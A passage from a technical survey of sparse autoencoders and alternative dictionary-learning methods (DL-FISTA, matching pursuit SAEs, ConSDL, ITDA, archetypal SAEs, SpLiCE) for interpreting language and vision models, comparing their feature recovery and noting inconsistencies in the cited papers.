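DL-FISTA did well on small problems. With 500 latents it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With 10,000 latents its mean correlation was only about 0.3 and it did worse than the probe. The paper gives the limit of DL-FISTA's success as 500 latents in one place and 1,000 in another. Even where DL-FISTA failed, it did almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. The SAEs did clearly worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and their codes gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

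At 5,000 latents, DL-FISTA and the SAEs had similarly low scores, while the oracle's was nearly perfect. So two different methods can score the same without having reached a limit, which weakens the argument Valentin and colleagues make from their benchmark.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning breaks down at scale, but a simpler explanation may be a lack of data. According to the captions, they used 5,000 training samples for all sizes. With 10 active latents per sample, each latent occurs in about 100 samples when there are 500 latents, but in only about five when there are 10,000. In a separate experiment with 100 latents, DL-FISTA's mean correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000, which again gives about 100 occurrences per latent. Lack of data alone could therefore produce roughly the limit they found. They varied the number of samples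 only at 100 latents, so the experiments don't show whether DL-FISTA would succeed at 10,000 latents with more data. It would certainly be slow, since its running time matched that of SAEs up to about 1,000 latents and then rose to as much as 6,000 seconds.

Lack of data is less likely to explain the SAEs' results on small problems. With 100 latents, the TopK and ReLU SAEs stayed at a mean correlation of 0.35–0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the data grew. Giving the SAEs more dimensions per latent didn't close the gap to the oracle either.

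A more powerful encoder didn't fix the problem with new combinations. In a task with three latents, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. The larger encoder recovered the pairs of latents seen in training almost perfectly, but it assigned every example of the unseen pair to one of those pairs.

### Swapping the solver on a frozen dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the problem lay in the atoms or the encoders by freezing the decoders of trained SAEs and computing new codes with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the encoder's code. If the problem lay in the encoders, the new codes should have scored close to the oracle.

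For most SAEs, the encoder and both versions of FISTA had mean correlations of only roughly 0.15–0.4, while DL-FISTA, using its own dictionary, reached 0.75–0.95 on problems it could handle. The two FISTA starting points gave the same result, as expected for a convex objective.

The paper says in one passage that swapping the solver doesn't meaningfully improve recovery, and in another that it consistently does, most of all on new combinations. Tuning the penalty probably explains some of this discrepancy. With 5,000 latents and the best $\lambda$, FISTA raised the score of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, but that is still far below the oracle's 0.95.

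The frozen dictionaries were poor. With 5,000 latents, the atoms learned by DL-FISTA and the SAEs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2–0.35 with the true ones. Correcting the atoms' lengths made no difference, so the error was in their directions. The encoders also did badly. Each sample had ten active latents, but the ReLU SAE activated about 120 atoms, of which about one was correct. The TopK SAE activated the right number, but only 3% were correct.

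TopK SAEs on small problems are an exception. With 100 latents, the TopK SAE's atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. When DL-FISTA used these atoms as its starting dictionary, its mean correlation was 0.87 immediately and 0.94 after five rounds of updates. With a random starting dictionary, it began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to get that far. Yet the TopK SAE's encoder scored only 0.35–0.45 in the experiments on training data, and only about half of the atoms it activated were correct. If those runs are comparable, the dictionary was good and the encoder limited performance, which is the opposite of the paper's main conclusion.

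The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this exception extends to larger problems. According to the text, TopK's advantage vanishes at scale, but according to the caption of a chart of the atoms' directions, TopK keeps a cosine similarity above 0.9 at every size. The text and caption also disagree about the chart of the head start from SAE atoms, which shows 5,000 latents according to the caption and 100 according to the text.

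### Better reconstruction with the wrong atoms

In the experiments of Smith and Mendoza-Smith, a better solver clearly improved an SAE's reconstruction and loss recovered without any change to its dictionary. This is compatible with the results of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who measured recovery of the true latents, because a solver can improve reconstruction and loss recovered without recovering the true latents any better.

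Suppose a network adds $a_1=(1,0)$ and $a_2=(0.6,0.8)$ with weights of 1, so that the activation is $(1.6,0.8)$. Suppose also that the learned dictionary contains $a_1$ and the wrong atom $b=(-0.6,0.8)$, whose cosine similarity with $a_2$ is 0.28. An encoder that takes dot products and removes negative values gives $a_1$ a weight of 1.6 and $b$ a weight of 0, with a squared error of 0.64. A solver finds

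$$2.2\,a_1+b=(1.6,0.8),$$

which has no error at all. But the weight on $a_1$ has moved from 1.6 to 2.2, further from its true value of 1, and the other atom still points the wrong way. The solver did its job, which is to fit the activation with the atoms it has.

### Sparse probing on Pythia and Gemma

On real language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used sparse probing instead. They trained a logistic classifier on the codes for each of eight text classification data sets and tested it on held-out text. The tasks include identifying a person's profession from a biography, the rating of a product review and the language of a passage. All figures are averages over three runs.

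| | Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 atoms | Pythia-70M, 2,048 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA | 95.79% | 92.38% |
| SAE | 94.63% | 92.21% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |

The caption of the paper's table for the right-hand column names Gemma-2-2B, but the text and the settings point to Pythia-70M.

On Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight data sets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. Its average lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 points on both models, which on Pythia-70M is about as large as the variation between runs. The paper states that SAE codes never beat the raw activations, but on one Gemma data set of news articles, the SAE codes were ahead by 0.07 points, which is well within the noise.

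The Pythia dictionaries were learned from only 50,000 tokens of text, far fewer than is usual for SAE training, which may have hurt the SAE's performance. The comparison still shows that an alternating method can learn 16,384 atoms from a real model's activations and produce codes at least as useful for classification as this SAE's.

High accuracy on these tasks doesn't mean that DL-FISTA found the model's features. In the synthetic experiments with 10,000 latents, the linear probe still separated high from low values of latent 1 well, even though its mean correlation with the true latents was below 0.1. The eight data sets also have no held-out combinations of concepts, so they can't be used to test whether DL-FISTA keeps its advantage on new combinations in real text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues leave that test to future work because no public benchmark for it exists.

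## Autoencoders trained with matching pursuit as the encoder

The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) trains its atoms by passing gradients through the solver, whereas DL-FISTA holds the codes fixed while it updates the atoms. The MP-SAE encoder runs matching pursuit for a set number of steps and has no weights of its own. *From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced MP-SAE in 2025 to test whether ordinary SAEs miss features that form hierarchies or that no single linear map can extract.

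### Training through the solver

The encoder subtracts a constant vector $b$ from the activation and runs matching pursuit on the rest. Each step adds $d_j^\top r$ to the weight of the chosen atom $d_j$ and subtracts $(d_j^\top r)\,d_j$ from the residual $r$. The training loss is the squared length of the residual after $T$ steps. If the encoder picked atoms $j_1,\dots,j_T$, the final residual is

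$$r_T=(I-d_{j_T}d_{j_T}^\top)\cdots(I-d_{j_1}d_{j_1}^\top)(x-b).$$

The choice of atoms is discrete and has no useful gradient, but for a given choice this expression varies smoothly with the atoms. Backpropagation can therefore compute how adjusting an atom would change the final error, including through its effect on all later steps.

The encoder selects atoms by the signed inner product, as non-negative matching pursuit does. Other versions, such as the encoder in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), compare absolute values and allow negative weights.

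Each new residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen:

$$d_j^\top\bigl(r-(d_j^\top r)\,d_j\bigr)=d_j^\top r-(d_j^\top r)\,\|d_j\|_2^2=0 .$$

The last step requires atoms of length one. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) used an implementation that doesn't enforce this, and atom lengths fell below one in some runs. If an atom has length 0.9, subtracting it from the residual, scaled by their inner product, leaves 19% of that inner product.

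Subtracting one atom changes how the encoder reads the next. If it picks atom $i$ and then atom $j$, the weight of atom $j$ is

$$d_j^\top(I-d_id_i^\top)(x-b)=\bigl(d_j-(d_i^\top d_j)\,d_i\bigr)^\top(x-b).$$

The encoder vector for atom $j$ depends on which atom $i$ was selected first, and that depends on the activation. In the four-atom matching pursuit example, the encoder vector for atom 2 is $d_2-\tfrac12d_1$ if atom 1 was selected first and $d_2-\tfrac12d_3$ if atom 3 was. An ordinary SAE has one fixed encoder vector per atom. An MP-SAE can therefore find features that aren't linearly accessible, even though its reconstruction is a weighted sum of atoms.

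### Hierarchies and feature absorption

*From Flat to Hierarchical* calls a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if atoms from different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular but atoms on the same level need not be. The paper argues that matching pursuit suits such dictionaries because each atom it selects explains something the previous one couldn't.

The proof above supports this only loosely, because it concerns the residual, not the next atom. The residual is perpendicular to the previous atom, so the squares of the next atom's cosines with those two vectors sum to at most 1. An atom with a cosine of 0.3 to the residual could still have a cosine of 0.95 to the previous atom. The residual may also overlap again with atoms chosen earlier, though the paper reports that it usually stays nearly perpendicular to all of them.

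Hierarchies also make SAEs prone to feature absorption, in which the atom for a specific concept takes over part of the direction of a more general one, whose own atom then activates too weakly or not at all. Suppose a parent concept has the direction $p=(1,0)$ and its child has $c=(0,1)$. An input that contains the parent with weight 2 and the child with weight 1 is $(2,1)$, and its code with the true atoms has an L1 norm of 3. If the dictionary has the merged atom $q=(p+c)/\sqrt2$ instead of $c$, the exact code is $p+1.41q$, with an L1 norm of 2.41. The merged atom therefore lowers the sparsity penalty, but it also reduces the parent's weight from 2 to 1. If both concepts had the same weight, the parent atom would be inactive.

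Matching pursuit picks the merged atom $q$ first, with a weight of 2.12, then $p$ with a weight of 0.5. This leaves a squared error of 0.25, and no atom has a positive inner product with the residual. With $p$ and $c$ as the atoms instead, two steps reconstruct the input exactly. In this example, training on reconstruction error would push an MP-SAE away from absorption, provided it has enough steps for both concepts.

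### The synthetic tree

The paper tested this on artificial data with 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven are parents, and three of those have three children each. A child can be present only with its parent, and never with a sibling, so most inputs contain one or two concepts, with an average of 1.36. The concepts start out perpendicular, and mixing siblings then makes them overlap.

The comparison included a ReLU SAE and a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest values across a batch, so the number of active atoms can vary between inputs. It also included a Matryoshka SAE, in which nested groups of atoms must each reconstruct the input, so the smallest group tends to learn general concepts.

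| Cosine similarity of siblings | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | child atoms absorb their parents | sometimes avoids absorption, but makes siblings negatively correlated | exact recovery |
| 0.3 | absorption, but some overlap within levels recovered | inconsistent | exact recovery |
| 0.6 | overlap partly recovered, best among children | overlap not recovered | hierarchy kept, overlap partly recovered |
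| 0.9 | degraded, with some overlap among children | degraded | degraded, with the hierarchy favoured over the overlap |

At zero similarity, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs usually activated the right atoms but gave parents too little weight when a child was present, as in the example with $p$ and $q$.

The conditions favoured MP-SAE in two ways. The other SAEs were trained to an average L0 of 1.36, while MP-SAE had no sparsity target and could continue until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the support stopped changing. Training therefore did not reward it for merging two concepts to use one fewer atom. The data also had as many dimensions as concepts, so there was no superposition. The experiment shows that MP-SAE can recover a small hierarchy, but not that it would do so with thousands of overlapping features and a limited number of steps.

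### Reconstruction in vision models

The main experiments on trained networks used the final layers of four vision models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, DINOv2 learns from images alone, and ViT is a standard vision transformer. The dictionaries had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions, and were trained on activations from ImageNet's 1.3 million images. On all four models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at comparable sparsity. The paper gives these results only in a chart.

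It treats them as indirect evidence that MP-SAE finds features that linear encoders can't. That evidence is weak because a better solver also improves reconstruction on a fixed dictionary, as the experiments with gradient pursuit and OMP showed, and it can do so while selecting the wrong atoms.

MP-SAE also kept improving when it used more atoms at test time than in training. With atoms of length one, no step of matching pursuit can raise the error. This is also true when matching pursuit runs on any SAE's frozen decoder, because it doesn't depend on training through the solver. By contrast, a TopK SAE's error can rise if it uses many more atoms than in training, because its decoder has adapted to sums of exactly $K$ atoms. A ReLU SAE stops improving once it has used all the atoms its encoder activates.

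### Features shared by images and text

CLIP and similar models place images and captions in one space, but SAEs trained on that space tend to learn separate atoms for the two. To measure this, *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses the modality score of atom $i$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}[z_i]},$$

which is 1 for an atom active only on images, 0 for one active only on captions, and ½ for one with equal average weights. The data came from COCO, a collection of about 100,000 images with five captions each, and every SAE used five active atoms.

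The scores of ordinary SAE atoms clustered near 0 and 1, while many MP-SAE atoms had scores in between. This held for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The paper suggests that the early steps capture what is specific to images or captions, leaving shared content for later steps. For example, the encoder might first select different atoms for a zebra photograph and a caption about a zebra, then select the same "zebra" atom for both.

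However, the score compares only average weights, so an atom that responds to zebras in images and to bicycles in captions could also score ½. A stronger test would check whether an image and its own caption activate the same atoms more often than an image and an unrelated caption do.

### More overlap in the dictionary, less in each code

The Babel function is another name for the cumulative coherence in the uniqueness theorems, the largest total overlap between one atom and any $s$ others:

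$$\mu_1(s)=\max_{|S|=s}\ \max_{j\notin S}\ \sum_{i\in S}|d_i^\top d_j| .$$

For the four-atom dictionary, $\mu_1(3)=1.5$, because atom 2 has an overlap of 0.5 with each of the others. Atoms 1 and 4 are perpendicular, so if only those two are active, the Babel function of the active set is zero.

MP-SAE shows this contrast on a large scale. In the vision models, its dictionaries had higher Babel values than those of ordinary SAEs, but the atoms it used together had lower values. In a one-pass encoder, every overlapping atom causes interference, so training pushes all the atoms apart. Matching pursuit subtracts each atom's contribution before it picks the next, so the dictionary can contain similar atoms as long as they are rarely needed together.

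The low overlap among selected atoms doesn't necessarily reflect how the network arranges its features. Smith noticed that gradient pursuit avoids atoms similar to those already in the code, even if the network represents both, and matching pursuit has the same tendency. Running matching pursuit on an ordinary SAE's dictionary would show how much of the low overlap comes from the solver alone.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same contrast on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The SAEs reconstructed the images themselves rather than a network's activations, so the atoms are small pictures that anyone can inspect. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity tested, despite having about half as many parameters. With ten active atoms, it kept improving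 as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off.

The atoms that MP-SAE used most often were pen strokes. Those with the largest average weights looked like clean whole digits and tended to come first. For an image of a zero with an extra stroke inside, two atoms captured the overall shape and later ones refined the outline. The ReLU SAE learned mostly whole digits and missed the inner stroke, while the other three built the shape from strokes. Costa and colleagues interpret the progression from coarse to fine as a sign of hierarchy. However, large weights tend to come first in any matching pursuit code, because each step picks the largest inner product, so the more informative result is that the early atoms look like whole digits.

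### Tests on language models

The first language model results are preliminary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* trained ReLU, TopK and matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) on a four-layer model with about a million parameters, itself trained on simple children's stories. The Babel results matched those from vision. The MP-SAE's error again fell steadily as it used more atoms, but only after enough training.

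In the vision experiments, the variety of atom combinations grew steadily with the number of active atoms, but in the language model it rose, peaked and then fell. The paper measures this variety by the effective rank of $Z^\top Z$, where each row of $Z$ is a code. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues after scaling them to add up to 1.

The paper doesn't claim that MP-SAE is better than other SAEs in general. Matching pursuit is greedy, so it may miss the best code, and it may be brittle under extreme noise. The design is also based on the assumption that conditionally orthogonal features can explain an activation one after another, so it may work poorly for flat, entangled or categorical structure.

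Chanin tested the design on Gemma-2-2B. He trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 atoms on 300 million tokens and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0 values of about 85 and 265. The MP-SAEs explained the most variance in every comparison and the Matryoshka SAEs the least. But every MP-SAE did worse than the other SAEs on more than 140 sparse probing data sets, whether the probes used one atom or 16. The MP-SAEs also had much more feature absorption, which the design was meant to reduce. Chanin doesn't call his tests rigorous, but he advises against MP-SAEs as a first choice for interpreting language models.

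The example with $p$ and $q$ suggests why absorption might return. With only one step for the input $(2,1)$, the true atoms leave a squared error of 1 and the merged atom leaves 0.5. The MP-SAE had enough steps on the synthetic tree, but on a language model it probably has far more features to explain than steps, so merging two features frees a step for another.

The sequential steps also make training slow. On an Nvidia H100, Chanin trained an ordinary SAE in about two hours and an MP-SAE in about 24 hours. Without a limit on the number of steps and a stopping threshold for the residual, training could take over 100 hours. A version that always took 85 steps trained more than three times as fast as the version with a variable number of steps, and it reconstructed slightly better.

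### Fitting the interference

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin's tests couldn't show what the extra atoms were doing. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore built artificial activations with known features. Their standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. The features vary in frequency, many are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which siblings are mutually exclusive. The SAEs had 4,096 atoms, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have too few atoms to give every feature its own.

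MP-SAE again had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on the direction of its atoms and on how well each atom detected its closest true feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with a detection F1 score of up to about 0.88. Logistic probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.97.

The researchers then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 without changing the number of features. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. The other SAEs then explained less of the variance, but MP-SAE explained more, even though its atoms matched the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAE uses accidental overlaps between features to reduce the residual. An atom can then enter the code because it happens to fit the residual, even if its feature is absent.

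This is good evidence that improving reconstruction can make the learned features worse. It doesn't show that matching pursuit always has this effect, because a dictionary of 4,096 atoms was too small to contain all the features. Once MP-SAE has used the atoms it has for the features present, it must still use its remaining steps on features that have no atoms.

### Fewer steps, or no gradient through the solver

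Some later designs keep only part of the iteration. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes the MF-SAE, which applies the first step of non-negative matching pursuit to all atoms at once and never updates the residual. A learned linear map transforms the activation before it is compared with the atoms. The MF-SAE uses as much compute as a TopK SAE of the same width, but it lacks the correction for overlapping atoms that distinguishes matching pursuit.

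In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 search for SAE designs that score well on SynthSAEBench. Claude found the 2010 paper on LISTA, the unrolled version of ISTA, and used it to build an encoder that corrects its first guess in a few more steps. Together with several other changes, this raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97. Using more than three steps, or more learned parameters in the solver, increased the variance explained, but the atoms no longer matched the true features well. Results on real language models were mixed, and Chanin suspects that some of the gains are specific to this synthetic data set.

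ConSDL, from *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), returns to alternating between updating the codes and updating the atoms. It solves for non-negative codes with FISTA, refits their weights without the L1 penalty, and then updates the dictionary with the codes held fixed, so no gradient passes through the solver. A further penalty discourages atoms that are active together from becoming too similar.

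They first tested how much a better solver helps when the SAE dictionary is frozen. They used a million artificial training activations, each with 768 dimensions and about 60 active atoms. The atoms column gives the average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms. The codes column gives the mean correlation between estimated and true codes, first for the SAE's encoder and then for FISTA.

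| True atoms | ReLU: atoms | ReLU: codes | TopK: atoms | TopK: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 / 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 / 0.95 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.02 / 0.02 |

FISTA nearly completes the recovery when the atoms are right but barely helps when they are wrong. This helps reconcile Barin-Pacela and colleagues' conflicting results on frozen dictionaries, since their larger SAEs had poor atoms.

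ConSDL recovered both atoms and codes almost perfectly at all four sizes, even when some atoms were much more common than others. DL-FISTA had failed at 10,000 latents, but it had only about five training samples per latent. In the ConSDL experiment with 12,288 equally common atoms, each atom occurred in about 4,900 samples. This fits the suspicion that DL-FISTA failed because it had too little data, though ConSDL also differs in its refit and its similarity penalty.

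Running a solver for many steps therefore doesn't have to spoil the features. Choi and colleagues trained six SAE designs, including MP-SAE, on the same data. The SAEs' recovery generally fell sharply as the dictionary grew and some atoms became much more common than others, so the data alone can't explain ConSDL's success. The missing gradient may have helped, but so may FISTA, the refit or the similarity penalty. Unlike in SynthSAEBench, though, the features occurred independently and the dictionary was large enough to hold them all. Testing ConSDL on SynthSAEBench, where features form hierarchies and outnumber the atoms, would show whether it avoids MP-SAE's problems there.

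Choi and colleagues measured agreement between separate training runs on real vision and language models. ConSDL's agreement was 17.6% higher for atoms and 35.9% higher for codes than the average of the same six SAE designs. In the synthetic experiments, agreement correlated closely with recovery of the ground truth. The link may be weaker in real models, where features that occur together may really be similar. The similarity penalty would then push every run away from those features in the same direction, and the runs would agree on the wrong atoms.

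## Dictionaries built under other constraints

ConSDL's similarity penalty limits how close two atoms may be if they are active together. Other methods limit what a single atom may be, for example by taking all atoms from stored activations or from the vectors of known words. Others restrict the weights or link them to one another. Such rules can reduce the computation needed to build a dictionary or make it easier to read, but they exclude dictionaries that might be right.

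### Stored activations as atoms

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary without learning any vectors. They go through a model's activations and keep the ones that the dictionary can't yet reconstruct:

1. Start with a small dictionary, such as the activations of common tokens.
2. Run matching pursuit on the next activation for a fixed number of steps.
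3. If the squared error is above a threshold $\tau$, scale the activation to length one and add it to the dictionary.
4. Continue with the next activation, and remove duplicates from time to time.

The user sets $\tau$ instead of the number of atoms, and a lower threshold gives a larger dictionary. (The paper's text describes matching pursuit, but its pseudocode calls OMP.)

The drawback is that an activation usually contains several features. Suppose two features have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the threshold is 0.2 and a code may use two atoms. The first activation, $(1,1)$, enters the dictionary. With only that atom, $(2,1)$ leaves a squared error of 0.5, so it enters too. The next activation is $(1,0)$, the first feature on its own. OMP reconstructs it exactly as $(2,1)-(1,1)$, and matching pursuit leaves a squared error of 0.18, so it isn't added with either solver. The dictionary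 can now reconstruct any activation in the plane without containing either feature.

If the same three activations had arrived in reverse order, $(1,0)$ would have entered the dictionary and $(1,1)$ would not. Leask and colleagues think data order could be very important for language models.

ITDA trains quickly mainly because it needs little data. It reached its best performance with 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs in the comparison used hundreds of millions. Leask and colleagues put its training time at 1% of an SAE's, but for GPT-2 small they report 8 minutes per dictionary and two to eight hours per SAE, which is about 2–7%.

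They also built dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, using a single consumer graphics card and a million activations. The largest model with openly available SAEs at the time had 27 billion parameters. The card didn't have to run Llama because the team had already collected the activations with remote-access tools. Collecting enough activations for a standard benchmark would have cost too much, so there are no reconstruction scores for either model.

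The evidence from Llama therefore consists of examples. The paper presents three hand-picked atoms from the 17,939 in the dictionary for layer 40 of the 70-billion-parameter model. One is active on the word "How", another on expressions of surprise and a third on offers of help with homework.

Each atom's label is the text and token that produced it. The label of the surprise atom is the word "surprising", which fits well. The label of the homework atom is the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, so a reader can't tell from it whether the word or its context matters.

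Whole codes are harder to read. For the word "clinical" in a medical abstract, the atom with the largest weight came from the phrase "two clinical cases" in another abstract. But the code also gave noticeable weight to atoms from a question about Python and a text about a LEGO set. Each step of matching pursuit selects the atom that best fits the residual, and stored activations contain much besides the feature a reader would notice.

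On two small Pythia models, ITDA generally recovered more of the loss than ReLU SAEs but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. Leask and colleagues say in one place that its scores for automatic descriptions are comparable to those of SAEs, and in another that they are worse than those of the newer designs. They don't recommend replacing good existing SAEs with ITDA.

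### Comparing models by their dictionaries

The labels make it possible to compare two models. The atoms of two SAEs are vectors in unrelated spaces, but an ITDA atom also identifies a place in a text, and both models can read the same text. Leask and colleagues compare dictionaries $D_0$ and $D_1$ by the Jaccard index of their labels,

$$\frac{|D_0\cap D_1|}{|D_0\cup D_1|},$$

which is the number of shared labels divided by the number of different labels in total.

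The ITDA index was tested on five copies of GPT-2 trained from different starting weights, where the task was to match each layer of one copy to the same layer of another. It succeeded in 88% of cases for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium. An earlier method, which describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, reached 87% and 78%. The widely used centred kernel alignment reached 69% and 61%.

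A second test combined the dictionaries of all layers into one per model. The Jaccard index was 0.56–0.59 between copies of the same model and 0.46–0.47 between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. This gap is weak evidence that the dictionaries differ in content, because GPT-2 medium has twice as many layers and so probably has a larger combined dictionary. A difference in size lowers the index even if the larger dictionary contains everything in the smaller one.

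### Mixtures of activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, allow mixtures of activations as atoms. Their aim is stability, since SAEs trained from different random seeds often disagree. Each atom must have the form

$$d_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i,\qquad w_{ji}\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_{ji}=1 ,$$

which puts it in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every activation. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman published in 1994. The encoder can be that of any SAE.

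With hundreds of millions of activations, the table of mixing weights $w_{ji}$ would be far too large, so Fel and colleagues cluster the activations with k-means and mix only the 32,000 cluster centres. These centres lie further inside the hull than the most extreme activations, so a relaxed version, RA-SAE, also lets each atom move a limited distance away from its mixture. Even with clustering, there are about 42 times as many mixing weights as numbers in the dictionary for activations with 768 dimensions.

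Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and its variants are older methods with similar constraints. NMF minimises the usual error $\|X-DZ\|_F^2$ but allows no negative numbers in $D$ or $Z$. Atoms therefore cannot cancel each other, which encourages them to represent parts of the data. NMF requires non-negative activations, such as the outputs of a ReLU. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in $D$, so it works for any activations. Convex NMF builds its atoms from mixtures of activations, much like an archetypal SAE, but has no encoder.

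For a fixed dictionary, non-negative ISTA with $\lambda=0$ finds non-negative codes. These codes aren't necessarily sparse, so Fel and colleagues added an L1 penalty and trained both factorisations by gradient descent.

The comparison used the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and about 90% of the weights at zero. Stability is the average cosine similarity between atoms from different runs after the best one-to-one matching. The last column comes from a separate test on collages.

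| | Variance explained | Stability | Largest overlap between two atoms | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.84 | 80% |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 81% |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 83% |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 76% |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 94% |

RA-SAE was about as stable as the factorisations and reconstructed almost as well as the TopK SAE. However, its dictionary contained near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the two most similar atoms. The dictionary's stable rank was also much lower than that of the TopK dictionary (5.9 against 142), which means that its atoms share a few dominant directions. Fel and colleagues count this as useful structure. Sharing these directions also raises the cosine similarities between any two such dictionaries, so a comparison with randomly chosen mixtures would help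 in judging the stability score.

The starting point may also contribute. In the published pseudocode, atom $j$ starts at cluster centre $j$. If all runs used the same centres, their dictionaries were identical before training, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random vectors in each run.

The test on collages is better evidence, because stable atoms can still be wrong. Each artificial image combined four objects from a list of 9 to 20, and the dictionary had one atom for each object on the list. Methods were scored on how accurately the best atom for an object, at the best threshold, predicted whether the object was present. Most did little better than always answering "absent", which would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the length of the list. Convex NMF, the most stable method in the first test, did worst of the five in this one. RA-SAE did clearly better than all the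 others except its unrelaxed version, which scored slightly higher.

In another test, Fel and colleagues looked for the atom closest to each class direction in the final layer of an image classifier. With 32,000 atoms on the ConvNeXt model, the average cosine similarity was 0.17 for the TopK SAE and 0.56 for the loosest RA-SAE. This advantage did not hold with 512 atoms, where the same relaxation scored 0.12, below the TopK SAE's 0.17.

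The hull constraint can exclude the true atoms. If features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are always both present, with weights between 1 and 2, every activation and every mixture of activations lies in the square $[1,2]^2$. The closest direction to the first feature inside that square is $(2,1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. Repeated runs could converge on this direction without finding the feature. Allowing atoms to leave the hull reduces this problem but loosens the constraint that was supposed to keep them stable.

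### Atoms with names

If a researcher chooses atoms for their meaning, there is no need to interpret them afterwards. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) does this for the image-text model CLIP. Its atoms are CLIP's vectors for the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, after filtering out near-duplicates.

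Image and text vectors occupy different regions of CLIP's space, so Bhalla and colleagues first subtract the average image vector from each image and the average concept vector from each concept, then rescale all the vectors to length one. A standard solver for the L1 objective, restricted to non-negative weights, then finds codes with 5 to 20 concepts. The method requires no training. Bhalla and colleagues exclude negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite ("tiger" has none), and even antonyms such as "day" and "night" don't point in opposite directions in CLIP's space. Allowing negative weights improved reconstruction slightly, but the selected concepts matched human captions less well.

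They also checked whether CLIP is roughly linear. They placed two images in opposite corners of a blank one and fitted the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two original images' vectors. On ImageNet the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to an equal mixture. But the average cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was 0.76, so the two originals accounted for only about 58% of the combined vector's squared length.

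To see whether the codes keep what matters, they rebuilt the image vectors from 20 to 35 concepts and used them to classify images by comparison with the names of the classes:

| | Caltech101 | SUN397 | STL10 | VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP vectors | 90% | 67% | 96% | 92% |
| SpLiCE reconstructions | 86% | 66% | 96% | 83% |

Accuracy fell little on three of the four data sets, but the reconstructions were often no closer to the original vectors than those from a random dictionary of the same size. Bhalla and colleagues believe that what the reconstructions miss is mostly unrelated to meaning. This may be true, but the classification test can't establish it. Class names are also text, so the test favors atoms made from text over learned atoms. The word list also has gaps. Many ImageNet classes are species such as "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names to the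 dictionary raised accuracy significantly.

SpLiCE is useful for examining image datasets. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small labelled pictures, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". On inspection, at least 70 of the 600 images in that class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

*PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses named atoms to change what language models write. GPT-4 wrote about 30 short texts for each of 40,000 common English words, and PaCE extracts one direction per word and layer from the target model's activations on these texts. For a task such as making responses less toxic, GPT-4 also sorts the words into harmless and undesirable ones.

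When the model runs, PaCE solves for the code of each activation with a penalty called the elastic net,

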